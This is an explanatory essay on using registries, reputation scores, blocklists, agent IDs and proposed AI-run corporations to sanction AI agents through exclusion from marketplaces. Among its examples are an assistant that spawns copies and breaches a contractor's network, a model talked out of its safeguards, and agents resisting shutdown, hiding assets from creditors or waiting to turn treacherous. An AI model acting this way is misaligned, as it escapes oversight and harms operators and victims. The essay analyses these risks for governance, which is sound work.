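# Reputation, Identity Registries and Exclusion from Marketplaces as Sanctions on AI Agents

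## What it means to punish an AI agent by shutting it out

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts on outside services, people or other agents. Such agents book travel, buy goods and negotiate on behalf of an operator, the person or firm that runs the agent and controls its accounts. Some will cheat by taking payment and delivering nothing, or by misdescribing what they sell. Courts ordinarily answer misconduct with damages, fines and prison, and it is hard to see how any of these would work on software. One proposed substitute is exclusion, in which a single counterparty, a platform, or a group of parties acting together refuses the agent future dealings or access. Exclusion requires an identifier (a name or cryptographic key) by which others recognise the agent from one dealing to the next, a record of conduct attached to that identifier, and counterparties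 who consult the record and act on it.

Lawyers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether shutting an AI agent out of a marketplace would work as a punishment. Some hold that an agent with a lasting identity and something to lose will behave better under the threat, much as a firm does. Others think the threat influences only the people behind the agent. A more sceptical group argues that agents built on language models, the text-producing systems behind most current agents, cannot have a reputation at all, because too little about them stays the same for a reputation to describe.

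### Why damages may fail

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court may order. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a party takes too little care and engages in risky activities too often. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as it would one of $30,000, since it loses the same amount either way. In Shavell's model, an injurer that must pay for all the harm it causes takes less care the less it owns, and takes none below some level of assets. An AI agent that owns nothing falls below that level. Shavell's remedies include compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for whoever controls the injurer, safety regulation and, where money cannot deter, imprisonment.

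Insurance and minimum asset requirements can be applied to AI agents fairly directly, but prison cannot. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes registered capital or insurance for agents, modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund whose value capped its owner's liability. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or incarceration could deter them. He adds that reputational penalties may not deter them either. Giving agents these values would not be safe, because an agent that valued its own money could come into conflict with the person it works for, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

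So exclusion faces the same difficulty as a fine. Its advantage over damages is narrow and practical. Counterparties impose the sanction simply by refusing to deal with the agent, so nobody has to find or seize anything.

### Registries, scores and blocklists

Suppose an agent sells concert tickets on an online marketplace, takes the buyers' money and sends no tickets. There are several ways to shut it out, and they withhold different things.

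A registry is a shared list that links agent identifiers to information such as owner, capabilities or conduct. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe an agent ID as a container for such information, including certificates that an issuer can later revoke. They compare the effect of certification to the way browsers flag websites that lack a secure connection. Removing the ticket seller from a registry deprives it of something only when buyers, or other agents, refuse to deal with anyone who is not on the list.

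A reputation score is a summary of reports on past conduct, attached to an identifier. As an agent's score falls, fewer parties will deal with it, so the ticket seller finds fewer buyers and gets worse prices. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) gives the example of Uber, where a low rating may put passengers off a driver and a rating below the platform's threshold may lead to deactivation, which permanently removes the driver from the marketplace. At that threshold, the score works as a blocklist, a list of identifiers that a service refuses to serve. Blocklists and revoked access keys cut an agent off from platforms and tools, such as the marketplace itself or the payment service the agent uses to take money. A single firm can impose such a ban immediately, but the ban covers only that firm's service.

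Each of these can be partial. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that, after a verified breach, each counterparty narrow the agent's standing in proportion to the breach and restore it once the agent has remedied the breach.

Exclusion might do good in three ways, which are easily confused. It may deter the ticket seller, or another agent in its position, from cheating because of what it would lose. It may prevent further misconduct, since a seller with no access to the marketplace cannot defraud anyone there again, whatever its objectives. Chan and colleagues rely on this when they observe that restricting an agent's interactions restricts the harm it can do. Exclusion may also warn others, so that a second marketplace turns the seller away before losing any money. Hu and colleagues describe reputation as both an informational device and a sanctioning institution, and the information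 can be useful even if the sanction deters nobody.

These effects depend on different conditions. Prevention requires only that the block works. A warning is useful only if the record is accurate and past conduct is some guide to future conduct. Deterrence has the most requirements, because somebody has to foresee the exclusion, count it as a loss and be able to change the agent's behaviour in response. A spam filter, for example, prevents a great deal of spam without deterring any program that sends it. Evidence that a blocklist has reduced fraud is therefore weak evidence that the threat of blocking changes what agents do.

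### What the ban falls on

The marketplace that bans the ticket seller also has to decide what to ban. The narrowest target is an instance, one running copy of an AI system with its own context and task. Chan and colleagues identify an instance by features such as its interaction history, memory and available tools, and liken it to the process number an operating system gives a running program. Two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, which is a reason not to treat them alike. Banning only the instance spares everyone else, but it is the weakest ban available because the operator can close that copy and start another.

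The "agent" that buyers see is usually a configuration of a model, its standing instructions, its tools and its stored memory, all trading under one name. A score normally attaches to that name. Hu and colleagues stress that any of these parts can change, and the agent's behaviour can change with it. If the operator swaps the model, the name keeps its five-star rating or its ban, even though the agent may no longer behave in the way that earned it.

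The marketplace could instead refuse every agent that runs on the same model. That would make sense if the model were at fault, for instance if it tended to invent ticket numbers whatever its instructions, but it would also shut out every honest operator who used it. Or the marketplace could close the operator's account, which would shut out all the agents the operator runs there, including the well-behaved ones. Enforcing that ban elsewhere requires identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legally identifiable person or firm, much as number plates and vehicle registries link cars to drivers. Once the marketplace knows who the operator is, an ordinary lawsuit may also be possible, and whether the agent itself owns anything matters much less.

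Whether exclusion can deter an AI agent depends on what is excluded. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an AI has no reason to change if the consequences of its misconduct fall on a different AI. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. In their example, a household lets an assistant improve its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in a cluster of cheap agents built on another company's model. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection. Banning the instances would now have no effect, banning the model would affect its other users,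 and banning the household's account would punish someone who had only tapped "Yes".

*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes how an agent later behaves. It adds that the effect may depend on whether the agent directs others, is a sub-agent created for a single task or is a peer from another organisation.

### The judges at the Champagne fairs

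The best-known model of exclusion by shared records concerns the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how these merchants could trust one another when no court could seize the goods of a cheat who had already gone home. In their model, traders meet in pairs, no pair meets twice, and each trader either deals honestly or cheats. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner suffers a loss. If nobody can find out what a trader did before, cheating has no later consequences, so everyone cheats.

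A judge who keeps records changes the outcome, even without any power to collect a debt. The sequence runs as follows.

1. Before trading, each merchant may pay a fee Q to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. They trade, or refuse to.
3. A merchant who dealt honestly with a cheat may pay a cost C to complain, but only if he made his enquiry beforehand.
4. The judge, whom the basic model assumes to be honest and always right, awards damages J.
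5. The cheat pays or refuses. A refusal goes on the record, and from then on merchants who enquire will not trade with him.

Honest trade is stable under these rules if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

Here δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts relative to this one, and f(J) is what it costs the cheat to pay J, including any wealth that the transfer wastes. The left-hand side is the value of all future honest trade after enquiry fees. It must be at least the cost of paying, or the cheat would refuse to pay. That cost must in turn be at least the extra gain from cheating, α − 1, or a merchant could cheat, pay the judgment and still profit. The award must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or the victim would not report the offence. In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest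 deal, and the enquiry fee takes a third of an honest deal's profit. With δ at 0.9, future trade is worth 6 and the extra gain from cheating is also 6, so traders have just enough reason to stay honest. The proof checks that a trader can never gain by breaking the rules once and then returning to them, which implies that no longer series of violations is profitable either.

Merchants need a reason to spend money looking up a stranger, and to turn down a profitable deal with someone who cheated somebody else. Milgrom and colleagues argue that the rules provide one by tying this public service to the merchant's own protection. A merchant who skips the enquiry loses his right to complain, and his partner, knowing this, will cheat him. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that control of entry did the same job at the fairs themselves, since a merchant not in good standing could not get in. An agent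 registry must also give people a reason of their own to consult it, because a bad entry does not hurt the agent if nobody looks it up.

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) acknowledges that its model does not explain how news of a fraud at one trading centre reached another, and it has difficulty ruling out a judge who takes bribes to hide an unpaid judgment. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) re-examined the historical evidence and found no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran public courts, and the wardens of the fairs were the counts' officials, who by the 1260s could confiscate, fine and imprison. If a foreign town failed to make a debtor pay, the wardens could, after at least three letters, threaten to ban all of that town's merchants. But this was a late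 step in a system that already had coercive power, and the ban applied to the town's other merchants as well as the debtor. The model's reasoning about incentives still holds, but the fairs are poor evidence that exclusion can deter cheating without a state behind it.

In the model, a medieval trader who cheats can pay damages, J, and trade again, so the threat of exclusion serves to collect those damages. This part of the model does not transfer to an agent without assets, which can return this way only if someone else pays.

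### How large a gain exclusion can deter

Without the fees and the damages, the calculation becomes quite simple. Let an agent in good standing earn π each period. If it stays honest, its income from the next period onwards is worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

today. This is its continuation value, what it stands to gain from future dealings if it remains in good standing. Now let the agent cheat once, for an extra gain g on top of this period's π. With probability p others detect the cheating and all future income ends. With probability 1 − p nothing happens and the agent carries on as before. Cheating therefore adds g and costs, on average, p times the continuation value. Exclusion deters if

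g ≤ pδπ/(1 − δ).

An agent that planned to cheat in every period until caught would face the same threshold. Setting p = 1, π = 1 − Q and g = α − 1 recovers the part of the fairs condition that compares future trade with the gain from cheating.

If an agent earns π = 10 per period, has a discount factor of δ = 0.95, and is caught with probability p = 0.5, its future profits are worth 0.95 × 10/0.05 = 190, and the threat of a permanent ban deters misconduct that gains it up to 95. This threshold is sensitive to both p and δ. If p falls to 0.1, the threshold falls to 19. If p stays at 0.5 but δ falls to 0.5, future profits are worth only 10 and the threshold is 5. With the original numbers, a ten-period ban deters misconduct that gains the agent up to about 38.

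The condition does not include the victim's loss. A fraud that brings the agent 200 is worth committing even if detection is certain, because the agent has only 190 to lose, whether the buyers lose 200 or 200,000. In that sense exclusion has its own judgment-proof problem, since an agent cannot lose more than its continuation value, just as Shavell's injurer cannot lose more than his assets.

The formula also assumes that π affects the agent's choices, which may be false if the agent's objective ends with its current task or its operator can replace it with a copy. It further assumes that a ban removes all future income. If the agent can still earn 8 of the 10 in other marketplaces, the ban costs it 2 a period, and the threshold drops from 95 to 19. Whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one, can reduce the loss further.

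The formula also assumes that honest agents never lose their standing because of false reports. Suppose instead that an honest agent loses its standing this way with probability 0.05 in each period, while a cheat still loses it with probability 0.5. Honesty then protects the agent less well, and the future it protects is worth less, so the largest gain from cheating that exclusion deters falls from 95 to about 44. Finally, the formula assumes that the same party cheats, suffers the ban and decides what to do next time. With AI agents, one instance may cheat while the ban falls on an account or a model, and the operator who could correct the fault may bear only part of the loss.

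## The view that a lasting identity lets exclusion deter the agent itself

A ban deters only if it falls on whatever decided to cheat, and bans on AI agents often will not. Arbel and colleagues would solve this by creating a new kind of company for AI agents to run. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, would register some agents as a limited kind of person that courts and trading partners could sanction. Both proposals rest on the claim that AI agents will do some harm that no human was in a position to prevent.

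### Why human liability may not reach far enough

Even thin identity, the link from an AI's action to a human, is hard to establish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who persuades one model to ignore its safeguards and has it start fifteen copies of another company's model, which then lure somebody else's innocent agent into a trap. Careful users also have a motive to keep agents from being traced to them, because simply running agents exposes them to liability.

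Thin identity would still leave many harms undeterred. The responsible human may be dead, abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find, and even a solvent owner who is easy to find may have had no reasonable way to stop the agent. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system in which, after a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree, victims could sue Wal-Mart but nobody could punish the employee. Wal-Mart should pay if it encouraged the killing or could easily have prevented it, but it usually could not have known, and it cannot watch every employee all the time. The employee knows what he is planning and can prevent the harm by not doing it.

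They argue that an AI agent is in a similar position, because its goals come from a mixture of training data, rewards, standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working. Nobody knows exactly what that mixture produces, and an owner who reviewed every decision would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. The comparison is imperfect because Wal-Mart cannot rewrite its employees' characters, whereas a developer can retrain a model and an operator can change its instructions. Humans may therefore be able to prevent a larger share of the harm when the worker is software.

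Sanctioning the agent itself makes sense only if the agent responds. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already change their plans when a tool is missing or a computer is slow, and that a legal penalty is one more constraint to plan around. The agent has to learn that the penalty exists, and the penalty has to interfere with its goals, but the agent need not fear it or suffer from it. Experiments are needed to determine how far current models behave this way.

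### Punishing the wrong twin

Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why a misdirected sanction fails. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. The problem is worse if the twins want the same things and neither minds which of them gets them, because Anna will confess to whatever Betty has done, and may first give Betty her money so that no court can take it. The law has to treat the twins as two agents and punish Betty when they are indifferent to each other, but treat them as one agent and punish both when they share their goals.

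Thick identity requires drawing these boundaries for AI systems so that each identifier matches one set of goals. Suppose there are two copies of the fraudulent ticket seller. If each copy cares only about the sales it makes itself, banning the guilty copy takes away everything it wants. If both simply want tickets sold, the ban does little to deter them, because the other copy can carry on selling. The marketplace cannot tell these cases apart by checking which model the copies run on. Copies that behave alike may have different goals, and Arbel and colleagues read some shutdown experiments as a sign that certain models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. There is also no agreed rule for when changing an agent's parts one by one makes it a different agent.

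### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. They expect the AIs inside it to organize themselves into a coherent unit, and they do not try to count the agents by looking inside the AI systems.

Suppose someone sets up an A-corp to resell concert tickets. She registers it under her name, and it receives a unique number. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It also has a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures, and the registry publishes a matching public key so that anyone can check them. The owner gives the private key to an AI manager, which can spend the A-corp's money and bind it to contracts. The manager issues more limited credentials, called tokens, to the AIs under it. One AI may only look up seat prices, while another may spend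 up to $100. A venue that receives an order can check the signature and the spending limit in a fraction of a second, and does not need to know which copy of which model sent it.

If the tickets never arrive, the buyer knows which A-corp to sue and the marketplace knows which number to ban. The A-corp cannot plead that a subordinate exceeded its instructions, because the law does not recognise any AI below the level of the A-corp. Investigators can follow the token back to the manager's key and from there to the owner, which establishes thin identity. The owner would have limited liability, so she would normally lose no more than she had invested.

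Arbel and colleagues think too few people would use such a system voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never got to choose a counterparty, and a money launderer prefers a partner who asks no questions. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents to register before doing business, and require businesses to check the registration. A business that failed to check might share the liability, and banks and payment services might have to turn unregistered agents away. Merchants in the model of the Champagne fairs consulted the judge to protect themselves, whereas businesses under this proposal would check because the law required it.

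### Why the agents inside would care

Arbel and colleagues argue that thick identity follows from what they call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power, without which it cannot run, whatever its goal. Writers on AI safety usually treat the tendency of goal-seeking systems to acquire resources as a danger. If Arbel and colleagues are right, it also means the law can sanction an agent by taking resources away. Their main sanction is damages, but they also count permissions, including licences and access to restricted markets, as resources, so the argument covers exclusion too. A ban reduces an agent's future income, π in the deterrence condition, whatever the agent wanted the income for.

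The manager therefore has reason to be careful with its key. If it gives full control to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend the A-corp's money on them or commit a crime for which the A-corp is liable, and the manager has no legal remedy. Arbel and colleagues imagine a manager instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and a copy of the same model whose goal is to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the copy research cars to the airport, and extend its permissions as trust grows. The copy might accept because it controls no money of its own. Even an AI with very different goals can do useful work under a token with narrow permissions, in return for using some of the A-corp's resources for its own purposes. If this is right, the A-corp's conduct will follow the goals of the AIs at the top, and a ban would hurt the AIs that could have prevented the fraud.

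Managers will sometimes misjudge whom to trust, and may not know their own goals. Selection is meant to deal with these mistakes. An A-corp whose AIs pursue conflicting goals wastes its money, can no longer pay for computing and stops running, so the A-corps that remain are those that happen to be coherent.

The resource argument has two weaknesses. An agent that needs resources may not need the ones a ban takes away, for example if it has only one flight to book and already has the money for it. The assets also ultimately belong to the human owner. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take everything out as dividends and close the A-corp. They reply that the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to give its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets as they like. Without such a salary, an AI manager that does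 not share the owner's goals has little of its own to lose.

### Registering agents that have no owner

An A-corp always has a human owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* focuses more on agents that have none, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. It borrows from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owners are out of reach. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's registration, which represents its right to operate in the economy. The paper sketches an individualist and a relational way to organise this.

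In the individualist design, each agent is a self-contained unit with a permanent identifier. Before issuing one, a registrar checks the agent's code and the identity of its operator, if it has one, and may demand a deposit, called a stake, that the agent forfeits for misconduct. If the agent cheats, the registrar revokes its registration. Other agents must then refuse to serve it or risk sanctions themselves, and the companies that supply language models check a list of sanctioned agents before granting access. The system could also let others seize the agent's assets without liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew legal protection from an offender and left the punishment to private individuals. The outlawed agent ends up in the informal economy or out of business, while similar agents that did no harm keep operating.

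The duty to refuse makes exclusion much more complete, since a trader cannot profit by quietly dealing with an excluded agent. It also makes mistakes more harmful. If the registrar revokes the wrong agent, even trading partners who know that it is honest must refuse to deal with it.

In the relational design, an agent's identity consists of who supervises it, whom it works with and which organisation it belongs to. It cannot register until a supervisor agrees to monitor it, and perhaps not until its peers accept it. If it then cheats, it bears the heaviest penalty, but its supervisor may lose some capacity or face closer monitoring, colleagues who should have monitored it may go on probation, and the organisation's reputation may suffer. The wardens of the Champagne fairs similarly threatened to ban all of a debtor's fellow townsmen. Punishing a supervisor does not deter the agent if the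 two have different goals, as with Anna and Betty, but it does give the supervisor a reason to watch the agent. This may be more useful than a direct threat when nobody is sure what the agent's goals are.

### Records that pass from parent to child

Both designs fail if a banned agent can copy itself and register the copy as a newcomer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* discusses preventing this by permanently recording the creator's address whenever one agent creates another. A buyer who looks up an unfamiliar ticket seller can then trace its lineage and find that its parent took money for tickets it never delivered.

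Under the individualist design, that discovery may not matter much. A child counts as new if it starts from default settings, has its own keys and keeps none of its parent's memory. The paper leaves open whether a sanctioned operator may create new agents at all, and suggests probation as a compromise. Under the relational design, the child inherits its creator's reputation. It must also find a supervisor and an organisation willing to risk collective punishment for it, and few are likely to take that risk if its creator is known to have cheated.

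Whether inherited bans add to the deterrent depends on the parent's goals. An agent that wants tickets sold, whether by itself or by a copy, loses more if its copies are banned too. An agent that cares only about its own sales does not, though it also gains nothing by copying itself to escape a ban. Inherited bans miss a new agent that an operator installs after deleting the banned one, because the new agent has no parent on record. The registry can link the two only through the operator. Inherited bans also punish honest descendants for what an ancestor did.

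### How fast selection works

Arbel and colleagues expect coherent A-corps to emerge "in the long run" and give no timescale. New A-corps will keep appearing while old ones fail, so selection never finishes. As an invented example, suppose half of all new A-corps are badly organised, and 20 per cent of these fail each year, compared with 5 per cent of the well-organised ones. The badly organised share of the population then settles at one in five. If only 10 per cent of the badly organised ones fail each year, it settles at one in three. Any steady supply of badly organised newcomers would similarly keep some in the population.

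The share falls if the newcomers improve, and Arbel and colleagues expect users to learn which models make good managers. They also suggest that developers could train whole A-corps instead of single models, with rewards suited to the entity that will later face the sanctions. Much of the selection would then happen before the agents reached the market, when failures do less damage.

A harder problem is that selection can favour A-corps that cheat when nobody is likely to notice, because cheating helps them keep the resources they need to survive. In the earlier example, with a detection rate of one in ten, any fraud worth more than 19 was profitable on average. An A-corp that recognised and took such opportunities would tend to do better than an honest competitor. Selection may well produce coherent A-corps, but it produces law-abiding ones only where detection is good.

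### Moving the money first

An AI manager with the master key can spend the A-corp's assets however it likes, so one that expects to lose a lawsuit can send the money elsewhere first, as Anna did. Existing law has partial remedies. Courts can undo transfers that debtors make to escape their creditors. They can also "pierce the veil", holding owners personally liable, when the owners left a company with too little capital or mixed its money with their own. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily for A-corps, and add that the cost of registering and funding each new A-corp discourages AIs from creating many of them. These remedies work best before the money is spent. If a manager has already spent it on computing for its own project, it has got what it wanted, and there may be nothing for the victims to recover.

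Owners can empty an A-corp too by taking out profits as they arrive. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that legal personality for AI could let humans hide behind "synthetic fronts", and points out that corporate law already struggles with the risks people take when limited liability protects them. Arbel and colleagues answer that owners would still lose their investment, and that the law could raise or remove the limit on their liability if experience showed the need.

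Exclusion has an advantage over damages here because reputation is harder to transfer than money. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests making digital identities non-transferable, so that a reputation stays with its holder. An A-corp with no money left can still lose its place on the marketplace, which is a loss if its managers wanted to keep trading. But a manager can hand its key to another AI, which would then hold the A-corp's good reputation without having earned it.

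### Giving agents more to lose

An agent has something to lose only if it is allowed to hold assets or earn a reputation, and it may use these for other purposes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites a game-theoretic argument by Salib and Goldstein (2024) that the threat of sanctions can deter AIs that own property, but not AIs without property rights, because they have nothing to lose. The opposing worry is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp would let such an AI build up money and a good record in the meantime.

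Arbel and colleagues reply that sophisticated AIs with bad goals will seek resources anyway, and that A-corps bring this into the open, where courts can confiscate the assets. A lawful way to prosper also makes going rogue less attractive. They expect many separate A-corps to develop, each with an interest in protecting the trade it depends on, so the others could act together against one that went rogue. AI managers would also need tools to monitor their subordinates, and humans could use the same tools to monitor A-corps.

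Whether wealth makes misconduct less attractive to an A-corp depends on how fast the possible gains from misconduct grow with its assets. Suppose an A-corp with assets W earns a tenth of W each period, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 50% chance of being caught. Permanent exclusion then deters one-off gains of up to 0.95W. If the most it could gain by misconduct is half of W, exclusion deters it at any size. But suppose the possible gain rises with the square of its assets and equals W²/1,000. On average, an A-corp worth 100 would lose 95 through exclusion to gain 10, while one worth 2,000 would lose 1,900 to gain 4,000. Exclusion stops deterring misconduct once assets pass 950. A very powerful agent might also be able to stop others from excluding it, which would further weaken the threat.

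Mutual defence among A-corps is also weak against an AI that waits for the right moment to cheat. Others can refuse to deal with a known cheat, but this AI has a clean record until it acts. Arbel and colleagues promise to answer objections about criminals who switch identities and about single catastrophic harms, but do not return to either.

A-corps might also take over much of the economy without treachery, simply by doing well. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the profits of automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could keep them out of critical sectors, or let them grow only as their record of trustworthiness improved. These measures assume that voters keep their influence in an economy where A-corps own a great deal. Limits on growth could in principle keep an A-corp below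 the size at which exclusion stops deterring it. But a patient AI with bad intentions would have an excellent record, so a fixed limit would be safer than one that rises with good behaviour.

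## The view that exclusion works only through the people behind the agent

An A-corp would give AI systems something of their own to lose. The opposing view is that almost every agent already has somebody behind it who can lose money, customers or a licence. On this view, an agent's identifier is useful because it leads to that person, and banning the agent works if the ban hurts the person enough that they change what the agent does.

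### Fixing the agent instead of threatening it

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt doubts that agents value money, liberty or their standing with others. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a robot maximises whatever its programmers told it to maximise, so a penalty affects its choices only if somebody has made the penalty part of its objective. Kolt also notes research in which some AI systems appear to seek power. The threat of losing access to a marketplace might influence such systems, but their power-seeking would be a poor basis for a sanction because nobody chose it.

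A company cannot fear a fine either, as Kolt acknowledges, but fines still influence companies because the people who own and run them want to keep the money. A bad reputation may work the same way. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that AI producers may be very sensitive to reputation and could perhaps train their agents to take it into account. If buyers stopped trusting ticket sellers built on one model, the model's developer would lose business and have a reason to retrain it.

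Kolt also argues that agents often do harm through incompetence, which incentives do little to correct. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar situation. Threatening the agent would not have given it the knowledge it lacked. Similarly, if a ticket-selling agent sells the same seat twice because it misreads seating plans, a ban won't correct the agent's reading, but its operator can add a check, rewrite the instructions or change the model.

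All this assumes that the operator can control the agent and see what went wrong. Kolt notes that shutting an agent down may be expensive when a lot depends on it, and that some agents might resist. Agents may also work too fast for people to follow, or do work that is hard to evaluate. Other AI agents could monitor them, but those can fail too. An operator may therefore be harmed by a ban without knowing what to fix.

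Linking agents to their operator can also deter larger frauds. In the earlier example, an agent earned 10 per period, and a 50 per cent chance of exclusion deterred frauds worth up to 95. Suppose an operator runs twenty such agents on one marketplace. If the marketplace bans only the agent that cheats, the threshold stays at 95. If it closes the operator's account, the operator risks the future income of all twenty agents, worth 3,800, and the threshold for a single fraud rises to 1,900. This advantage disappears if the operator cheats through all twenty at once and the marketplace is no more likely to notice, because each fraud is then worthwhile if it brings in just over 95.

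### An ID for each instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session, and a user who regenerates an answer creates a new instance. A ticket-selling agent's ID might include a unique string of characters, as well as links to safety tests of its model, its standing instructions, complaints about earlier sales, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. The complaints could concern only this instance, every instance the same user has run, or every instance of the same model version.

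A buyer could use this information to check for a safety certificate before paying, an investigator to find out whom to investigate after an incident, and someone dealing with a malfunctioning agent to find out whom to ask to shut it down. Existing systems often don't provide it. An API key, the code with which software identifies itself to an online service, usually shows which user or device is calling that service, but it does not stay with an agent from one service to the next. An ID could stay with the agent and show different information to different readers, so that only government authorities saw the user's name.

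An AI instance that ends with its conversation earns nothing afterwards, so it loses nothing from a ban. Its ID can support a sanction only by identifying someone who will continue to do business, usually the user or the deployer (the organisation that runs the system for its users). Yet Chan and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to attach a user's identity to the ID only when the stakes are high, for example when a company's AI system interacts with critical infrastructure.

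An ID also has to be hard to fake. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the buyer, invent one and attribute it to a respectable deployer, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with the first two attacks, and existing standards for tying an ID to an agent's output may help with the third. Even then, the buyer has to trust whoever wrote the ID. If any of this fails, the ban may punish an operator who did nothing wrong.

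*IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents handle money or contact real people. For instance, a payment service might slow down agents that lack IDs but should still serve them.

### Tying the agent to a legal person

Identity binding begins when somebody verifies who a person or company is. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues add that this need not be the user. A manager who reviews the agent's work, the user's employer, and an insurer could each be accountable for some of what the agent does.

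Banks verify their customers, so an agent that acts through a bank account leaves a trail to a known customer. Many other accounts lead only to a pseudonym, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system. Adding the operator's identity to the agent's messages would only partly solve this, because others can remove the label and it would expose private information. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the identity and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

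Binding can help before anything goes wrong. Passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when the ride service has checked the driver's identity, and buyers may similarly prefer agents whose operators they could sue.

Even when the operator is known, the agent's own ID is useful because it lets a marketplace act against the particular agent at fault. If an attacker hijacks one of an operator's twenty ticket sellers, the marketplace can stop that one and leave the rest running. Chan and colleagues warn that thieves can steal IDs, and that leaked records of an agent's activity would help attackers choose targets. Theft is especially serious when bans extend to the operator, since the owner of a stolen ID could lose a whole business over someone else's fraud.

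### Who registers, who checks and who pays

Checks on who is behind an agent are often called "Know Your Agent", after banks' know-your-customer checks. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for a public registry of agents and describes how a legal duty to check the registry would work.

Her model is company registration. A company must give an address and name someone to receive legal papers, so a customer with a complaint does not have to find the shareholders. If the law made users or developers liable for their agents, each agent's public record would have to name an accountable person or company. Everyone who dealt with the agent would have to confirm that its registration was valid, as employers must confirm that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Revoking the registration would then act as an off switch, because the agent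 would quickly lose its economic value and whoever profits from it would lose the income.

Hadfield accepts that private registries are possible, but they can govern only their own members' dealings and would not help a stranger harmed by an agent. She also thinks agents may eventually need to own property and answer lawsuits themselves, so her registry could serve A-corps as well.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes three levels of registration, encouraged by incentives instead of imposed as a duty. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes standard registration as a record of the agent's function, the responsible deployer, the data the agent may use and its degree of autonomy. In return, the deployer gets legal protection, including limited liability. Full registration also requires an agreed procedure for disputes and a surety bond,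 which guarantees money for claims. Insurers, courts and counterparties could consult the registry, which would run on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Werbach expects the information to make insurance for agents possible, and the system to sustain itself without government mandates.

If exclusion works through the deployer, limited liability is an awkward reward for deployers who identify themselves, because it reduces the potential losses that are supposed to keep them careful. Werbach has two partial remedies. Courts could hold deployers liable despite the protection in some cases, and the bond secures some money in advance. A deployer that lost its registration would presumably lose the protection too, and would be fully liable for whatever the agent did next. That would matter much less to a firm without assets than to one with them.

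*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a stricter scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which no agent could do anything of consequence unless a registered legal person answered for it. The person who creates an agent registers it at the start, because later registration leaves no record of who authorised its earlier acts. Before the agent does something important, each party's software checks the act against the authority on record, and blocks it or refers it to a human if it exceeds that authority. Werbach's bond and dispute procedure, by contrast, apply only after the act. Revocation under AULA ends the agent's authority, so the other participants' software rejects it. On devices with special hardware, revocation can also stop the machine.

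A government could fund and run the AULA registry itself, or set standards for an accredited independent registry and leave others to build and fund it. In either case, the registry would be independent of the companies whose agents it lists. But the protocols come from a private company, Nooriam, and governments would rely on it to specify and certify them unless an independent body took over.

### What the law requires in late 2026

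In late 2026, almost all registration duties for AI agents were still proposals. *Law at the Speed of AI* looked at digital identity systems in Australia, Singapore, India, Vietnam, the United States and the European Union and found none in force that covered agents. Early that year, Hadfield noted that the United States had no AI-specific registration regime, whereas China had registries for algorithms and chatbots.

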